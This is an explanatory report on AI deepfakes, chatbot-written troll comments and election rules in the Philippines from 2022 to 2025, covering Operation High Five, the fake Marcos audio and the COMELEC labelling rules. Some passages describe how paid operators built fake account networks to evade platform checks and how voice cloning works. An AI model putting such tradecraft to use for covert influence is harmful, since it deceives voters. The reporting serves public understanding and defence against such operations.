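# Deepfakes, AI disinformation and election rules in the Philippines, 2022–2025

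## Paid political trolling and how AI entered it

Philippine politicians have paid people to praise them and attack their rivals from fake or disguised accounts since at least the 2016 presidential election. AI-generated material became part of this trade between the presidential election of May 2022 and the midterm elections of May 2025. It included short written comments that a chatbot produced in bulk, as well as deepfakes, which are images, video or audio made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. The best-known deepfake was an audio clip from April 2024 in which President Marcos seemed to order the use of force against China. Older methods also continued, including cheapfakes, which are deceptive pictures or clips made without AI by cutting, relabelling or simple editing. Here, disinformation means false content spread in order to mislead, while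 misinformation means false content whatever the intent.

### The political background

Filipinos elect their president and vice-president separately. In 2022 Ferdinand "Bongbong" Marcos Jr., son of the dictator Ferdinand Marcos Sr., ran for president in alliance with Sara Duterte, daughter of the outgoing president Rodrigo Duterte. Both won by wide margins but later fell out. In February 2025 the House of Representatives impeached Vice-President Duterte, which would have sent her to trial in the Senate. The Supreme Court stopped the case that July on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the accusations were true.

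On 11 March 2025 Philippine police arrested Rodrigo Duterte in Manila at the request of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which accuses him of murder as a crime against humanity. The charge concerns his anti-drug campaign, in which police say they killed 6,200 suspects. The midterm elections on 12 May were for more than 18,200 posts, including half the seats in the Senate. Neither Marcos nor Sara Duterte was a candidate, but analysts treated the vote as a proxy battle between their camps.

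The Commission on Elections (COMELEC), a constitutional body, runs Philippine elections and makes the rules for campaigns. It also collects candidates' spending reports, which omit most of the money described below.

### How a paid operation works

Much of what outsiders know about paid political trolling in the Philippines comes from anonymous interviews with the workers. For *Architects of Networked Disinformation*, Ong and Cabañes (2018) interviewed twenty of them between December 2016 and December 2017: six advertising and public relations (PR) strategists, five anonymous influencers and nine operators of fake accounts. Some shared their passwords, so the researchers could compare the interviews with what the workers had posted.

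The strategists at the top had day jobs promoting household brands at small agencies, and they planned political campaigns in much the same way, with an objective, a core message and a posting schedule. They hired influencers with 50,000 to 2 million followers, who often ran joke or inspirational-quote pages, to turn the message into memes and hashtags. Below the influencers, fake-account operators liked, shared and commented to meet a quota. The aim was to make a politician look popular enough that real supporters would spread the message for free.

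Most of the low-level operators Ong and Cabañes met were junior staff in politicians' offices, and they got no extra pay for trolling. One recent graduate on a mayoral candidate's staff added only 20 friends to her fake account, while colleagues used sexualised profile pictures to collect 500. The researchers suspected her of sabotaging the account.

By 2022 the work had become more specialised. For *Influence Operations as Brokerage*, Gaw, Agonos and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 people who had done covert work, most of it for national campaigns, and confirmed that each had been paid regularly. They found that the candidate stays away from the people who run the accounts. A political intermediary chooses a lead, who may be an independent consultant or come from an agency. The lead assembles a small team of content creators, troll managers and data analysts, and hires video editors or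 minor influencers as needed. Staff seldom meet, and they use dummy accounts even with each other. One strategist said a team might set up a fake agency to break the paper trail and dissolve it afterwards.

A troll manager told the same researchers how he created the accounts. He registered them with SIM cards, checked their messages on a burner phone, listed them in a spreadsheet and gave each one a persona, taking names and photographs from people he knew. He opened them about three hours apart to avoid Facebook's checks. He managed 50 accounts when he started and later had to make 1,500. He estimated that 500 accounts were worth about PhP 100,000, or PhP 200 each. Other teams sold guaranteed numbers of likes, shares and comments.

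Automation was available long before ChatGPT, but the strategists of 2016 and 2017 thought little of it. One of them told Ong and Cabañes that bots were "stupid and obvious and easily killed" and could not inspire engagement. The strategists preferred to hire people with an ear for popular slang and humour. Ong, in a chapter of *Digital Hate*, argued that their trade is older and more deeply rooted than Duterte's campaign and grew out of corrupt practices in the local creative industries. The strategists did not regard it as Duterte's invention either.

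### What influencers cost in 2022

Influencers are the most visible part of the system and among the best paid. In *Political Economy of Covert Influence Operations in the 2022 Philippine Elections* (2023), published by the media-support organisation Internews, Gaw, Bunquin and colleagues tried to estimate what influencers cost. They began with 21 interviews, eleven of them with influencers. Only 16 per cent of the people they invited agreed, and some of the others sent hostile emails.

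The interviews suggest that the market had no fixed rates. Campaigns hired smaller influencers job by job and put prominent ones on a retainer, usually through a go-between and without a written contract. More famous influencers earned more, and one political consultant said that the best-known earned millions of pesos. Influencers were also paid more to change sides. A campaign strategist described winning over a major influencer who was attacking his client. He said he paid an informant close to the influencer, learned that the influencer was angry about a politician's late payments, and made a generous offer. For ordinary production work, the leader of a team of about five that made memes and attack videos reported pay of PhP 20,000 (about USD 360) a month for 40 pieces. He knew the middleman but never learned who was paying.

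To estimate the total, the researchers scored accounts on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and TikTok against 18 indicators of their networks, behaviour and content. They kept the 1,425 statistical outliers, about four-fifths of which were on YouTube and TikTok. They multiplied the number of posts each account made from October 2021 to May 2022 by a price per post. The prices came from a PR firm's records of what commercial brands had paid more than 300 influencers, adjusted for follower numbers.

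Posts about the presidential and vice-presidential races would have cost about PhP 1.5 billion (USD 27 million) if every post earned a fee, or about PhP 600 million if the most expensive quarter of accounts worked for a flat retainer. The researchers attributed PhP 351 million of the lower estimate to accounts supporting Marcos and PhP 135 million to accounts supporting his main rival, Leni Robredo.

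These numbers are better evidence of the size of the market than of what any one politician spent. VERA Files, in *The power and cost of socmed influencers in the 2022 elections*, reported that candidates had spent up to PhP 1.5 billion outside their declared expenses, but the researchers behind the estimate did not trace any payments. They inferred from an account's behaviour that it was probably working for someone, so they also put a price on unpaid enthusiasts who behaved the same way. They called the split between candidates crude. Some of their choices lowered the estimate, because they applied TikTok's rates, the lowest they had, to every platform and counted only influencers.

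### False content in the 2022 campaign

The longest-running falsehood of the 2022 campaign was that the elder Marcos's dictatorship had been a golden age. Networks of YouTube and TikTok accounts had spent years spreading this claim, and his son's promise that the country would rise again depended on it. Gaw, Bunquin and colleagues found that during the campaign itself, influencers relied less on outright false claims than on coded language that evoked falsehoods their audience already knew. Such posts contain little that fact-checkers can check or moderators can remove. TikTok users also made what researchers call evidence collages, which layer pictures and text to look like proof.

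The paid workers whom Gaw, Agonos and colleagues interviewed said they mostly made flattering content about candidates. They edited photos and videos, and sometimes made memes, to show a candidate as warm, capable or destined for office. One team produced a video presenting its candidate as the reincarnation of Manuel Quezon, a president of the 1930s and 1940s, because the two men looked alike. Such workers have reason to describe their own work favorably, and the interviewees of 2016 and 2017 also blamed others for the real lies. Still, the account fits what the Internews researchers observed from outside.

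People wrote the posts, edited the pictures and registered the accounts by hand, with no need for AI. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, six months after the vote. The machine learning that mattered was the platforms' own. Influencers chose hashtags so that TikTok's recommendation system would show political videos to people who had not searched for them.

### Operation High Five

The clearest documented case of generative AI in paid political trolling comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025), which describes accounts the company had banned. One group of these accounts had been writing about Philippine politics. OpenAI linked the activity to Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company, but did not give its evidence for the link. It named the operation "High Five" after the five TikTok channels involved and the cheerful emojis in many of the comments.

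The operators used ChatGPT for three tasks. They gave it social media posts about political events, especially ones involving Marcos, and asked it to suggest themes for replies. They then had it write large batches of comments on each theme, typically up to ten words long, in English and in Taglish, the everyday mixture of Tagalog and English. They also used it to draft sales pitches and statistical analyses of the operation, probably for an existing client and future ones. Some of the other output was ordinary commercial marketing, as one would expect from a PR firm with several customers.

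The comments praised Marcos and his initiatives or criticised Sara Duterte. Some called her "Princess Fiona", after the ogre princess in the *Shrek* films. Beltran noted in *Pro-Marcos Jnr Philippines-originated ChatGPT accounts banned over AI misuse*, a report for the South China Morning Post, that memes casting her as Fiona had circulated for years.

The five channels began posting in mid-February 2025, as the national campaign period opened. They carried the same videos under different captions. Dozens of other TikTok accounts then posted the generated comments under the videos, presumably to make the channels look popular. These accounts had no videos, followed nobody and usually had zero to ten followers. On Facebook, accounts apparently created in mid-December 2024, most with no friends, commented on news stories from mainstream outlets. COMELEC's September 2024 rules already banned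 campaigning through fake accounts.

High Five drew little response. OpenAI found none among its thousands of comments that drew more than single-digit replies, likes or shares, and most drew none at all. The operators' prompts show that they wanted to flood Facebook comment sections, but their several hundred comments under one post by the broadcaster ABS-CBN were among some 23,000. The TikTok channels had between 6,000 and 12,000 followers each, and their videos drew from under 100 to over a million views. OpenAI advised treating these figures with caution because so much of the surrounding activity was fake. It placed High Five in Category 2 of the six-level Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads. Category 2 means activity on several platforms with little sign that real people picked the material up.

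Comparing High Five with earlier descriptions of paid trolling shows fairly clearly that the chatbot replaced script-writing for the lowest tier of fake accounts and some of the strategist's paperwork. It did not make the accounts more believable. The troll manager of 2022 had built personas and tried to give each one 10,000 followers, whereas High Five's commenters had little of either. Easily produced text is of limited use without credible accounts to post it, and the strategists' old complaint about bots applies here almost unchanged. The operators evidently still saw some value in the tool, since they tried several times to regain access after the ban. OpenAI can see only how people use its own models, so the case is weak evidence of how common the practice was.

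Who paid for High Five remains unknown. OpenAI referred only to a "presumed" client and did not accuse the government of commissioning the work. Cabalza (2025) reported in *OpenAI bans Philippine users behind pro-government drive* (Philippine Daily Inquirer, 10 June) that Comm&Sense had not answered a request for comment. Neither the firm nor Malacañang, the presidential palace, appears to have replied publicly since.

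The Palace did comment that month on AI content from the other camp. *Palace scores Bato, Baste for 'irresponsible' sharing of AI video*, a report by Esguerra for the state-run Philippine News Agency, says that on 16 June the Palace criticised Senator Ronald dela Rosa and Davao City's mayor, Sebastian Duterte, for sharing an AI-generated video. In it, two male students explained why they opposed the vice-president's impeachment. The video carried an #AI hashtag, but many viewers, including dela Rosa, took the students for real people. Unlike High Five's comments, the video was shared by a real person with an audience.

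### Counting fake accounts in 2025

Rodrigo Duterte's arrest set off a surge of false claims online. Supporters called the arrest a kidnapping, insisted that the ICC had no jurisdiction and harassed relatives and other victims of the drug war. It is hard to establish how much of this came from real people. The most widely quoted figures come from Cyabra, an Israeli company that sells fake-account detection. Reuters published them on 11 April 2025 in a report that Interaksyon carried as *Fake accounts drove praise of Duterte and now target Philippine election* (2025).

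Cyabra studied three samples, all from X (formerly Twitter). The company uses software to assess, from an account's behaviour, whether a real person runs it. The signs of fake accounts it cited included simultaneous posting, identical text and shared hashtags.

| Conversation on X | Profiles examined | Share judged fake |
|---|---|---|
| Rodrigo Duterte's arrest | 1,890 | About a third |
| The midterm elections, 1 January to 10 March 2025 | 2,154 | 37% |
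| The administration-backed coalition | 3,033 | About 45% |

For comparison, Cyabra said the share is usually 7 to 10 per cent in heated online debates worldwide and was 16 per cent in the discussion of Romania's cancelled election of December 2024.

The suspect accounts, a third of the total, wrote about 1,300 of the more than 5,500 posts and comments on the arrest, or about a quarter. Their posts and comments received only a little over 7,000 likes, comments and shares, roughly five each. Cyabra also reported 11.8 million views, but that figure is a potential audience, and nobody counted how many people saw the posts. Cyabra later claimed in *Fake Profiles Swarmed Philippines Elections* that fake profiles played a massive part in boosting support for the Duterte family, which went well beyond anything it had measured.

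Cyabra's exact percentages deserve less confidence than the headlines gave them for other reasons too. Coordinated fake accounts very probably did take part in these conversations, given what is known about the trade, but the company has a commercial interest in finding fakes, and the published accounts of its work give no error rate. Real fans also post the same slogans at the same moment, and paid operators try hard to make that happen, so any software would struggle to tell fans from fake accounts. X was a minor platform for covert influencers, with only about 6 per cent of their accounts in the Internews study. Cyabra thought a single source likely but did not trace who ran the fake accounts. It used AI to detect them and did not report that AI had written their posts.

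Cyabra found fake profiles across the political spectrum, with the highest share in the discussion of the administration's own coalition. Politicians used the findings selectively. House leaders allied with Marcos warned of fake pro-Duterte accounts manipulating the midterms, the Daily Tribune (2025) reported on 20 April.

The same methods continued after the election. When the Supreme Court stopped the impeachment case against the vice-president, pro-Duterte accounts flooded the court's livestream, and partisan influencers falsely announced that the justices had cleared her. The Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (PCIJ) traced one viral version, which simply placed the claim that she was innocent over a photograph of the justice who wrote the decision.

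### Accounts from China

Foreign operators also used chatbots to write about Philippine subjects. OpenAI's *Operation "Nine—emdash Line"* (October 2025) described a small network of banned ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that wrote English-language posts attacking Marcos. The name refers to the nine-dash line, which China uses to mark its claim to most of the South China Sea, and to the em dashes that revealed a chatbot had written the posts. The accounts also wrote about Vietnam's alleged environmental damage in those waters and disparaged Hong Kong's democracy activists.

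The operators posted about the Philippines mostly on X. Many posts alleged that Marcos had used drugs or manipulated elections. OpenAI again assigned Category 2, since most posts got little or no response and often the only replies came from the network's own accounts. The operators carelessly used stock photographs as profile pictures and kept default account names. Journalists at Philstar.com independently found part of the network, and that part had kept posting on X after OpenAI closed the ChatGPT accounts.

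Some of the drug posts came with a video that seemed to show Marcos taking drugs. The chatbot wrote the text of these posts, but someone had made the fake video without OpenAI's models, and the Philippine government had already denounced it as a deepfake or a digitally altered clip. In 2026, OpenAI's next reports on malicious uses of AI described another cluster of accounts on X that had used a picture of Marcos taking drugs in a cartoon, which also drew almost no response.

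## The fake audio of President Marcos, April 2024

The fake audio of April 2024 drew a far bigger response than Operation High Five's chatbot comments. It played over a slideshow of South China Sea pictures, and in it a voice very like President Marcos's seemed to tell the armed forces to retaliate against China. Nobody has publicly established who made the audio.

### What the voice said

VERA Files' *Audio clip of Marcos calling Duterte’s ‘gentlemen’s agreement’ with China treason FAKE* (2024) has the fullest transcript, taken from a TikTok copy lasting two minutes and 14 seconds. The voice, speaking a mix of English and Filipino, said it had told "our brave soldiers" to "retaliate against China if necessary". It then called the "gentlemen's agreement", an alleged secret understanding between former president Rodrigo Duterte and China's leader, Xi Jinping, "a clear form of treason against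 our motherland" and said that officials would investigate.

In a version that Rappler described, the voice told the "armed forces and special task groups" to act as they saw fit if China attacked. Both orders were conditional, but some headlines left that out. The pictures showed Chinese activity in the disputed waters and included photographs released by the Philippine Coast Guard.

The script was close to what politicians had been saying. On 10 April Marcos told reporters he was "horrified" by the idea that a secret agreement had compromised Philippine sovereignty. He did not call it treason, but Senator Risa Hontiveros had used the word in a resolution seeking an inquiry. The clip was circulating by 20 April, when preparations for the yearly Balikatan military exercises with the United States were already in the news. The exercises opened on 22 April with some 11,000 American and 5,000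 Filipino troops, according to South China Morning Post's *‘Audio deepfake’ of Marcos Jnr ordering military action against China*.

Soldiers were unlikely to act on a TikTok video, since real orders pass down a chain of command. Officials worried more about foreign policy. Dale de Vera, an assistant secretary at the Presidential Communications Office, told reporters that earlier deepfakes of Marcos had been playful, showing him singing and dancing.

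### How voice cloning works

Voice-cloning software separates the words a person speaks from the way the person sounds. Developers train a neural network on recordings of many speakers until it can represent a voice's pitch, timbre and rhythm as a set of numbers. The software then computes such a set from a sample of a new speaker and uses it to generate speech in that person's voice. The user either types the words, which is called text-to-speech, or records them and has the software replace the voice, which is called voice conversion. Voice conversion keeps much of the recording's timing and emphasis. Presidents are easy targets because hours of their speech are public. The method and program used to make the Marcos clip are not known.

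The slideshow made the forgery easier because the audio didn't have to match a moving mouth. It also made some common advice for spotting deepfakes unusable. Jocel de Guzman of Scam Watch Philippines, an awareness group, told the South China Morning Post that people should check whether the lips match the audio and whether the eyes look natural, but listeners to this clip could judge only the voice.

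### Spread and official response

Police traced the clip to a YouTube channel called Dapat Balita after a tip from a member of the public. By the time they announced this on 25 April, the channel had closed and another with the same name had reposted its videos. Both had around 127,000 subscribers, according to Atlas News' *Pro-Duterte Group or Individual Likely Behind Deepfake Audio of Philippine President* (2024).

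On TikTok, one copy received 149,900 likes and 11,800 comments before it was taken down. A Facebook user's re-uploads got another 2,837 reactions, comments and shares, and other TikTok users reposted the video. The clip reached a large audience, but these counts don't measure how many people believed it.

The communications office issued its denial on Facebook on the evening of 23 April. It called the clip an "audio deepfake" and said of the supposed order, "No such directive exists nor has been made." It did not name China. The police and the Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT) opened inquiries, and the justice secretary ordered the National Bureau of Investigation (NBI) to investigate. The communications office also contacted Facebook, Google and other platforms. On 26 April it announced that the clips were down, but VERA Files still reported copies on TikTok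 in its 10 May fact-check.

### How long the clip went unanswered

The most detailed reconstruction of those first days is *Voice-Cloning as Crisis Threat* (Zagrusvon, 2025), a master's dissertation at Auckland University of Technology. Zagrusvon tried to measure how long the fake voice circulated before an official denied it, but by then the original video had disappeared. Five web archives and caches held no copy of its page, and searches of Facebook, YouTube and X found no surviving post with the audio.

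Zagrusvon therefore used vidIQ, a commercial tool that tracks YouTube channels. Its daily figures, which followed Auckland time, showed about 1.24 million views for Dapat Balita on 20 April and a fall of 957,551 views on 21 April. vidIQ also listed four recent videos with titles about fighting between China and the Philippines. Zagrusvon combined this data with VERA Files' date for the TikTok copy and placed the upload between 8 p.m. on 19 April and 7:59 p.m. on 20 April, Philippine time. The denial came at 8:31 p.m. on 23 April, so the clip had been public for between 72 hours 32 minutes and 96 hours 31 minutes.

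The upload time is less exact than the minutes suggest. vidIQ's statistics cover the whole channel, and a sudden fall in views could mean that YouTube removed a video or discounted fake views, or that the owner hid or deleted something. Zagrusvon acknowledges these limits and treats the upload time as an estimate.

The choice of video is also doubtful. Zagrusvon's leading candidate has a title saying that Marcos "ordered retaliation against China", but vidIQ dates it 21 April, after the estimated window. A video dated 20 April, "The Philippines will attack China! PBBM [President Bongbong Marcos] has given the go-signal", fits better. Its title also matches the name of a deleted upload in a later complaint to the police, quoted in GMA News' *Social Media group files complaint over Marcos deepfakes*.

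The broad result holds without vidIQ, because if someone posted the TikTok copy at any time on 20 April, the denial came at least 68 hours later. It is unclear when officials first heard of the clip, so this gap does not show how quickly they reacted.

Zagrusvon also found no sign that any platform had put a public warning label on the audio. This evidence is weaker, because a label would have vanished with the video and the search took place more than a year later. The finding rests largely on the lack of any mention of a label in news reports and surviving traces. It is plausible for Facebook, because its owner, Meta, was not due to start labelling AI-generated audio until May 2024. Zagrusvon also could not establish how many people heard the clip before the denial.

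### Who made it

Officials offered several explanations over the next ten days but published little evidence for any of them. On 25 April a Palace official said "foreign intruders" might be responsible (Mangaluz, 2024, *Foreign entities eyed in Marcos deepfake clip*). By the next day, the communications office thought a "foreign actor" was likely (TIME, 2024, *Philippines Says 'Foreign Actor' Behind Deepfake of Marcos Urging Combat With China*). It attributed the suspicion to the DICT and did not elaborate (Flores, 2024, *'Foreign actor' seen behind BBM audio deepfake*).

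Caliwan (2024), in *ACG boosts cyber patrols, tracks culprits behind PBBM 'deepfake'*, quoted a police finding that a Facebook page also called Dapat Balita had managers in the Philippines and Pakistan. This does not identify who made the audio. The police said the page dated from 19 April 2021, whereas Zagrusvon gives 19 April 2024. The later date would suggest that someone created the page for this clip. But 2021 is probably right, because Caliwan quotes the police directly. The page was therefore more likely an established outlet for false stories.

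On 27 April the police said they had identified a "possible source" but did not know how involved that person was, according to the Presidential Communications Office's *PNP identifies possible source of deepfake PBBM audio*. A day later Deputy Speaker David Suarez said he suspected the audio came from "somewhere in the south of the country". Duterte comes from Davao City in the south, and his allies had been attacking Marcos's China policy. Suarez gave no evidence, according to ABS-CBN's *House leaders call for inquiry into 'deepfake' Marcos audio* (2024).

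The National Security Council suggested a possible link to the Balikatan exercises. Days later, the Cybercrime Investigation and Coordinating Center, an agency under the DICT, rejected the idea that a country was responsible. Its deputy director said in ABS-CBN's *Who's behind the 'deepfake' audio of President Marcos?* that investigators were looking for a person and that the overlap with Balikatan was a coincidence.

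On 2 May an official of the National Intelligence Coordinating Agency said, "we have identities already," according to Daily Tribune's *NICA knows Marcos deepfake creators* (2024). He added that the culprits came from one country but used a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location, in another. However, Caliwan's *Socmed group files complaint vs. culprits behind PBBM 'deepfake'* (2024) reported that on 14 May the police had an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, but had not identified a culprit.

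Some of these statements are compatible, since a person working abroad would be a foreign actor without working for a foreign state. Outsiders have had almost no evidence to check. Atlas News blamed a pro-Duterte group that had Chinese help, citing the quality of the voice and phrases common among Duterte's supporters. Neither is strong evidence, because anyone can copy slogans and voice-cloning tools were widely available. Ramon Beleno III, a political scientist in Davao, told the South China Morning Post that Beijing and its Philippine supporters had no interest in raising tensions. The motive may also have been money. Dapat Balita posted other videos with titles announcing Chinese bombing and the destruction of a Philippine ship, a common way to attract views, though vidIQ put the channel's earnings on 20 April at only about $9 to $27.

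On 14 May a private association of social media broadcasters filed a complaint with the police against several accounts, citing the cybercrime law and the penal code's ban on unlawful publication. The police were still asking the group to show that it could file on the President's behalf, although The Philippine Star's *Social media users charged over Marcos deepfake* (2024) made the complaint sound like a prosecution. They also warned that tracing the culprits could take months. Since then, neither prosecutors nor investigators appear to have announced a charge or a final finding about the audio.

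### The drug video of July 2024

Three months later the government faced another recording, and this time the poster was known. On 22 July 2024, hours before Marcos's State of the Nation Address, the vlogger Claire Contreras published a video of a man who looked like the President apparently sniffing white powder. Contreras, a Duterte supporter, is known online as Maharlika. Organisers also showed the video at an anti-Marcos rally in the United States, reportedly to Filipinos from Los Angeles. People called it the "polvoron" video, after a crumbly sweet whose name stood for cocaine.

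The NBI and the police presented their findings the next day. Tupas (2024), in *NBI, PNP findings show ‘polvoron’ video fake*, reported that NBI agents had compared the man's features with Marcos's using a video spectral comparator, which forensic examiners use mainly on disputed documents. The police ran an AI detection tool and listed differences in the ears, eyes, nose and sideburns. Both agencies concluded that the man was not Marcos, and the police added that someone had made the video with AI. The differences they listed support the claim about identity better than the claim about AI, since an unaltered video of a lookalike would show them too.

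VERA Files asked the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, part of an India-based alliance against misinformation, for its opinion on the video. According to VERA Files' *Polvoron video crumbles*, the unit ran the video through a detector called SensityAI and saw signs of a face swap, in which software lays one person's face over another's. The overlay can break when the head moves suddenly or an object covers the face, exposing parts of the original face. SensityAI's heat map marked the lower jaw differently from the rest of the face, and the unit took this to be the real man's jaw showing through.

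Another detector, Hive, gave mixed results, with signs of manipulation at several points but some overlap with "no-deepfake" readings. After examining a better copy, the unit reported "possible tampering" with the face. The Palace treated this as vindication, according to The Philippine Star's *AI experts debunk Marcos’ alleged drug snorting video* (2024). The analysis supports the government's account, though its wording is more cautious than that of the police. Contreras could not explain how she had established that the man was Marcos, according to Manila Bulletin's *Chavez*.

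In April 2025 the NBI filed complaints of inciting to sedition against Contreras and Harry Roque, Duterte's former spokesman. Another vlogger had linked Roque to the video's spread. GMA News' *NBI files inciting to sedition raps vs. Harry Roque, vlogger Maharlika* reported that Roque called the testimony against him hearsay and welcomed the complaint as a chance for Marcos to disprove the drug allegations in court, while Contreras said her defence was the truth.

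### Testing an official denial

Governments have an interest in calling embarrassing recordings fake, and these denials become easier to believe as people see more deepfakes. How well the public can check a denial depends partly on what the recording shows. A presidential order to retaliate against China would normally leave other traces, such as news coverage, an official transcript or military movements. None appeared in April 2024, and anyone could compare the clip with what Marcos had actually said about the secret agreement.

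That is stronger evidence than the available technical analysis. The Palace gave no technical analysis in its denial, and Deep Media (2024), a company that sells detection software, rated the audio only "64%+ Fake". Private drug use would leave no public record, so the case that the July video was fake depended much more on forensic work. The outside examination was important because the NBI and the police both answer to the President's cabinet.

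Detection tools can also disagree about the same clip. When the Deepfakes Analysis Unit examined a clip in which Marcos seemed to insult members of Congress, three audio tools did not classify the voice as AI-generated, but another detector and an expert rated the video a probable deepfake, according to VERA Files' *Video of Marcos saying he has a lot of dogs in Congress*. An average score can also be misleading. VERA Files' *Video showing Marcos collapsing, being taken to hospital is fake* explained that Hive gave the clip a low overall score, but an analyst noticed that some segments scored very high.

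An official denial is therefore easier to trust if it identifies the copy that experts examined, gives each tool's result and lets an independent laboratory repeat the work. Finding the original footage is often better. To check a video in which the Palace press officer Claire Castro seemed to apologise to the Dutertes, VERA Files searched her recorded briefings. Its article *Claire Castro did not apologize to the Dutertes* pointed out that the same strands of hair stuck out in the original and the altered version, which readers could see for themselves.

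## What COMELEC's rules on AI required

By early June 2024, weeks after the fake Marcos audio, COMELEC's chairman, George Garcia, had proposed banning AI and deepfakes from the 2025 campaign. Resolution 11064, which COMELEC adopted on 17 September 2024, instead allowed candidates to use AI if they labelled the result. It also prohibited anyone from using deepfakes, fake accounts and similar methods to spread false information about candidates or the election.

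### A ban or a label

Garcia wanted candidates who used AI to face prosecution and disqualification. According to Patinio's *Comelec wants raps, DQ vs. poll bets who use AI, deepfake* (2024), he warned that "the entire country could face chaos" because AI could falsely make a person seem bad, very good or good-looking.

The Legal Network for Truthful Elections (LENTE), a group of election lawyers, replied in a position paper on 3 June. It had studied disinformation policies in other countries and concluded that controlling content led to "censorship and abuse", as Galaura (2024) reported in *COMELEC urged to regulate AI and deepfakes, not content*. LENTE preferred transparency, reasoning that people who supply political content behave better when they expect to answer for it. Its director, Ona Caritos, also wanted a code of conduct for PR firms that produce political propaganda, which LENTE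 had been requesting since 2019. Such a code would have addressed paid propaganda more directly than labels on AI videos could, but COMELEC did not include one in the resolution.

Caritos made her case on 18 July at a COMELEC forum at the University of the Philippines. Oliver Reyes, a law lecturer at the university, told the forum that COMELEC should regulate the platforms instead of the campaigns. He thought this "more constitutionally sound", because the speech on a platform is not the platform's own. According to Manila Bulletin's *Comelec launches task force to fight 2025 poll disinformation*, COMELEC acknowledged that no Philippine law defined AI or deepfakes or punished their misuse, but said it would use its own rule-making powers.

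The day after COMELEC released the rules, Garcia told senators that the commission would "not absolutely prohibit" AI, which he said could be helpful if used properly. According to *No absolute ban of AI from poll campaign*, he also hoped that platforms would now remove false material on the day COMELEC asked, since earlier requests had sometimes taken months. COMELEC had largely accepted LENTE's argument about AI as a tool, but the resolution also contained a good deal of the content control that LENTE had warned against.

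### Registration and the Task Force

COMELEC's general campaign rules had a single provision on online disinformation in 2019 and a slightly longer one in 2022, according to a history published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions. The 2024 rules were the first issued as a separate resolution. These rules, *Guidelines on the Use of Social Media, Artificial Intelligence, and Internet Technology* (2024), assigned enforcement to Task Force KKK sa Halalan. KKK stands for the Filipino words for truth, honesty and justice. COMELEC had created the unit in July 2023 as Task Force Kontra Fake News and formally launched it under the new name at the 2024 forum.

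The heads of COMELEC's education and law departments led the Task Force. The Task Force could monitor accounts, investigate reports, demand explanations, file complaints and ask platforms to remove material. It relied on other agencies, including the NBI and the national police, for police work.

Candidates and parties had until 13 December 2024 to register their official accounts, pages, websites, podcasts, blogs and vlogs. They submitted a form, a copy of an identity card and a notarised affidavit. In the affidavit, they and their social media managers promised not to misuse AI or social media for false information and not to let foreigners fund or use the campaign. The education department and the Task Force reviewed each application, and the seven commissioners approved it. COMELEC then published the list so that voters could check whether a page belonged to a candidate. Anyone who failed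 to register had to explain why COMELEC should not file a complaint, and the Task Force would ask platforms to remove the account or its content.

The first version of the rules also applied to accounts that private supporters used mainly for campaigning. COMELEC dropped that part within two months, after the dispute described below.

### Labelling a 30-second video

The disclosure duties are easiest to follow with an example. Suppose a candidate for mayor releases a 30-second video in April 2025. The campaign used AI to add a cheering crowd and to make the candidate sound fluent in a regional language.

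COMELEC required disclosure for all campaign materials of candidates and parties that "utilize artificial intelligence technology", and it set no minimum level of use. Its definition of AI included systems that use language or manipulate images, so material with automatic captions or a photograph cleaned up by software might have needed a label too.

The label must state that the team manipulated the content with AI, explain in detail what it changed, and confirm that everyone depicted gave prior consent. The candidate can consent, but the rules do not explain how this requirement applies to an AI-generated crowd of people who do not exist. Read literally, the rules would have required consent from every recognisable person if the team had altered footage of a real rally. The consent requirement has a larger effect on attack videos. It made COMELEC's disclosure rule a partial ban for candidates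 and parties, because they could not lawfully publish an AI-made depiction of a rival, even a clearly labelled parody, unless the rival had agreed to it.

In a video, the label must appear in writing and be read aloud, at both the beginning and the end. COMELEC required "a considerable amount of time" for this but did not specify how many seconds. A campaign might write: "We manipulated this video using artificial intelligence, which generated the crowd and the candidate's voice. Everyone shown gave prior consent." At 150 words a minute, this 20-word label takes about eight seconds to read, so reading it twice would take up about 16 seconds of a 30-second video.

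In still images, such as a poster made from the video, the label must be at least as large as the largest text, contrast with the background and be set apart, for example in a box.

The team must also add a technical mark. This can be a visible or audible watermark, cryptographic metadata (a protected record stored in the file) or another method that shows when the video was created and how it was edited. *COMELEC Social Media Rules*, a guide by the law firm NDV Law, pointed out that COMELEC gave no technical specification. Two campaigns could therefore both comply but use marks that no single tool could read. Metadata is also easy to lose, for example when someone records the screen.

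If the team runs the video as an online political advertisement, COMELEC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing Republic Act No. 9006* (December 2024) also require the ad to name the candidate who benefits and the person who paid, with their addresses.

A viewer can remove even a perfect label by cutting off the first and last few seconds of a clip and reposting the rest. COMELEC required "any entity involved" in distributing AI-made election media to make sure it carried the label, but did not explain whether this included an ordinary person who shared a clip. Platforms had to label AI-manipulated material only after the Task Force notified them, and then by "reasonable mechanisms". The resolution set no deadline or fine.

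If the team leaves out the label, the Task Force has to notice that it is missing before it can act. It can then order the candidate or party and the social media manager to explain themselves, and ask the platform to remove the video.

### The six prohibited acts

The labelling duty applied to candidates and parties, but a separate part of the resolution applied to "any individual". It prohibited six acts:

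- using fake accounts, bots or groups of fake users to amplify false information
- coordinated inauthentic behaviour and the use of "hyperactive users", meaning inauthentic users who post far more than average
- making and spreading deepfakes, cheapfakes or "softfakes", which COMELEC defined as subtle edits meant to influence opinion
- using fake and unregistered accounts
- making and spreading fake news
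- using AI-made content without the required disclosure

COMELEC prohibited all six acts only when a person committed them to spread disinformation or misinformation for or against a candidate or party, or against COMELEC and the election system. The prohibition would therefore not have covered an unlabelled but accurate AI video by a private supporter. The ban on fake accounts had a similar gap. Praise and insults like Operation High Five's are hard to call false, so to apply the ban COMELEC would have had to treat the invented supporters themselves as the disinformation.

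The definitions also have problems. COMELEC defined misinformation as false information "regardless of whether there is intent to mislead", so the term includes honest mistakes. Its definition of fake news includes misinformation but requires an intent to deceive. It also mentions "malinformation", which the resolution never defines. There is no exception for satire.

The prohibition applied only during the election and campaign period, from 12 January to 11 June 2025, so it would not have covered the audio of April 2024. Operators could also prepare fake accounts in 2024 without breaking the rules until they used them after 12 January. For candidates the period was arguably shorter, because Philippine law applies prohibitions specific to candidates only once the campaign begins, which was 11 February for the Senate and 28 March for local posts.

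### An anonymous deepfake of a rival

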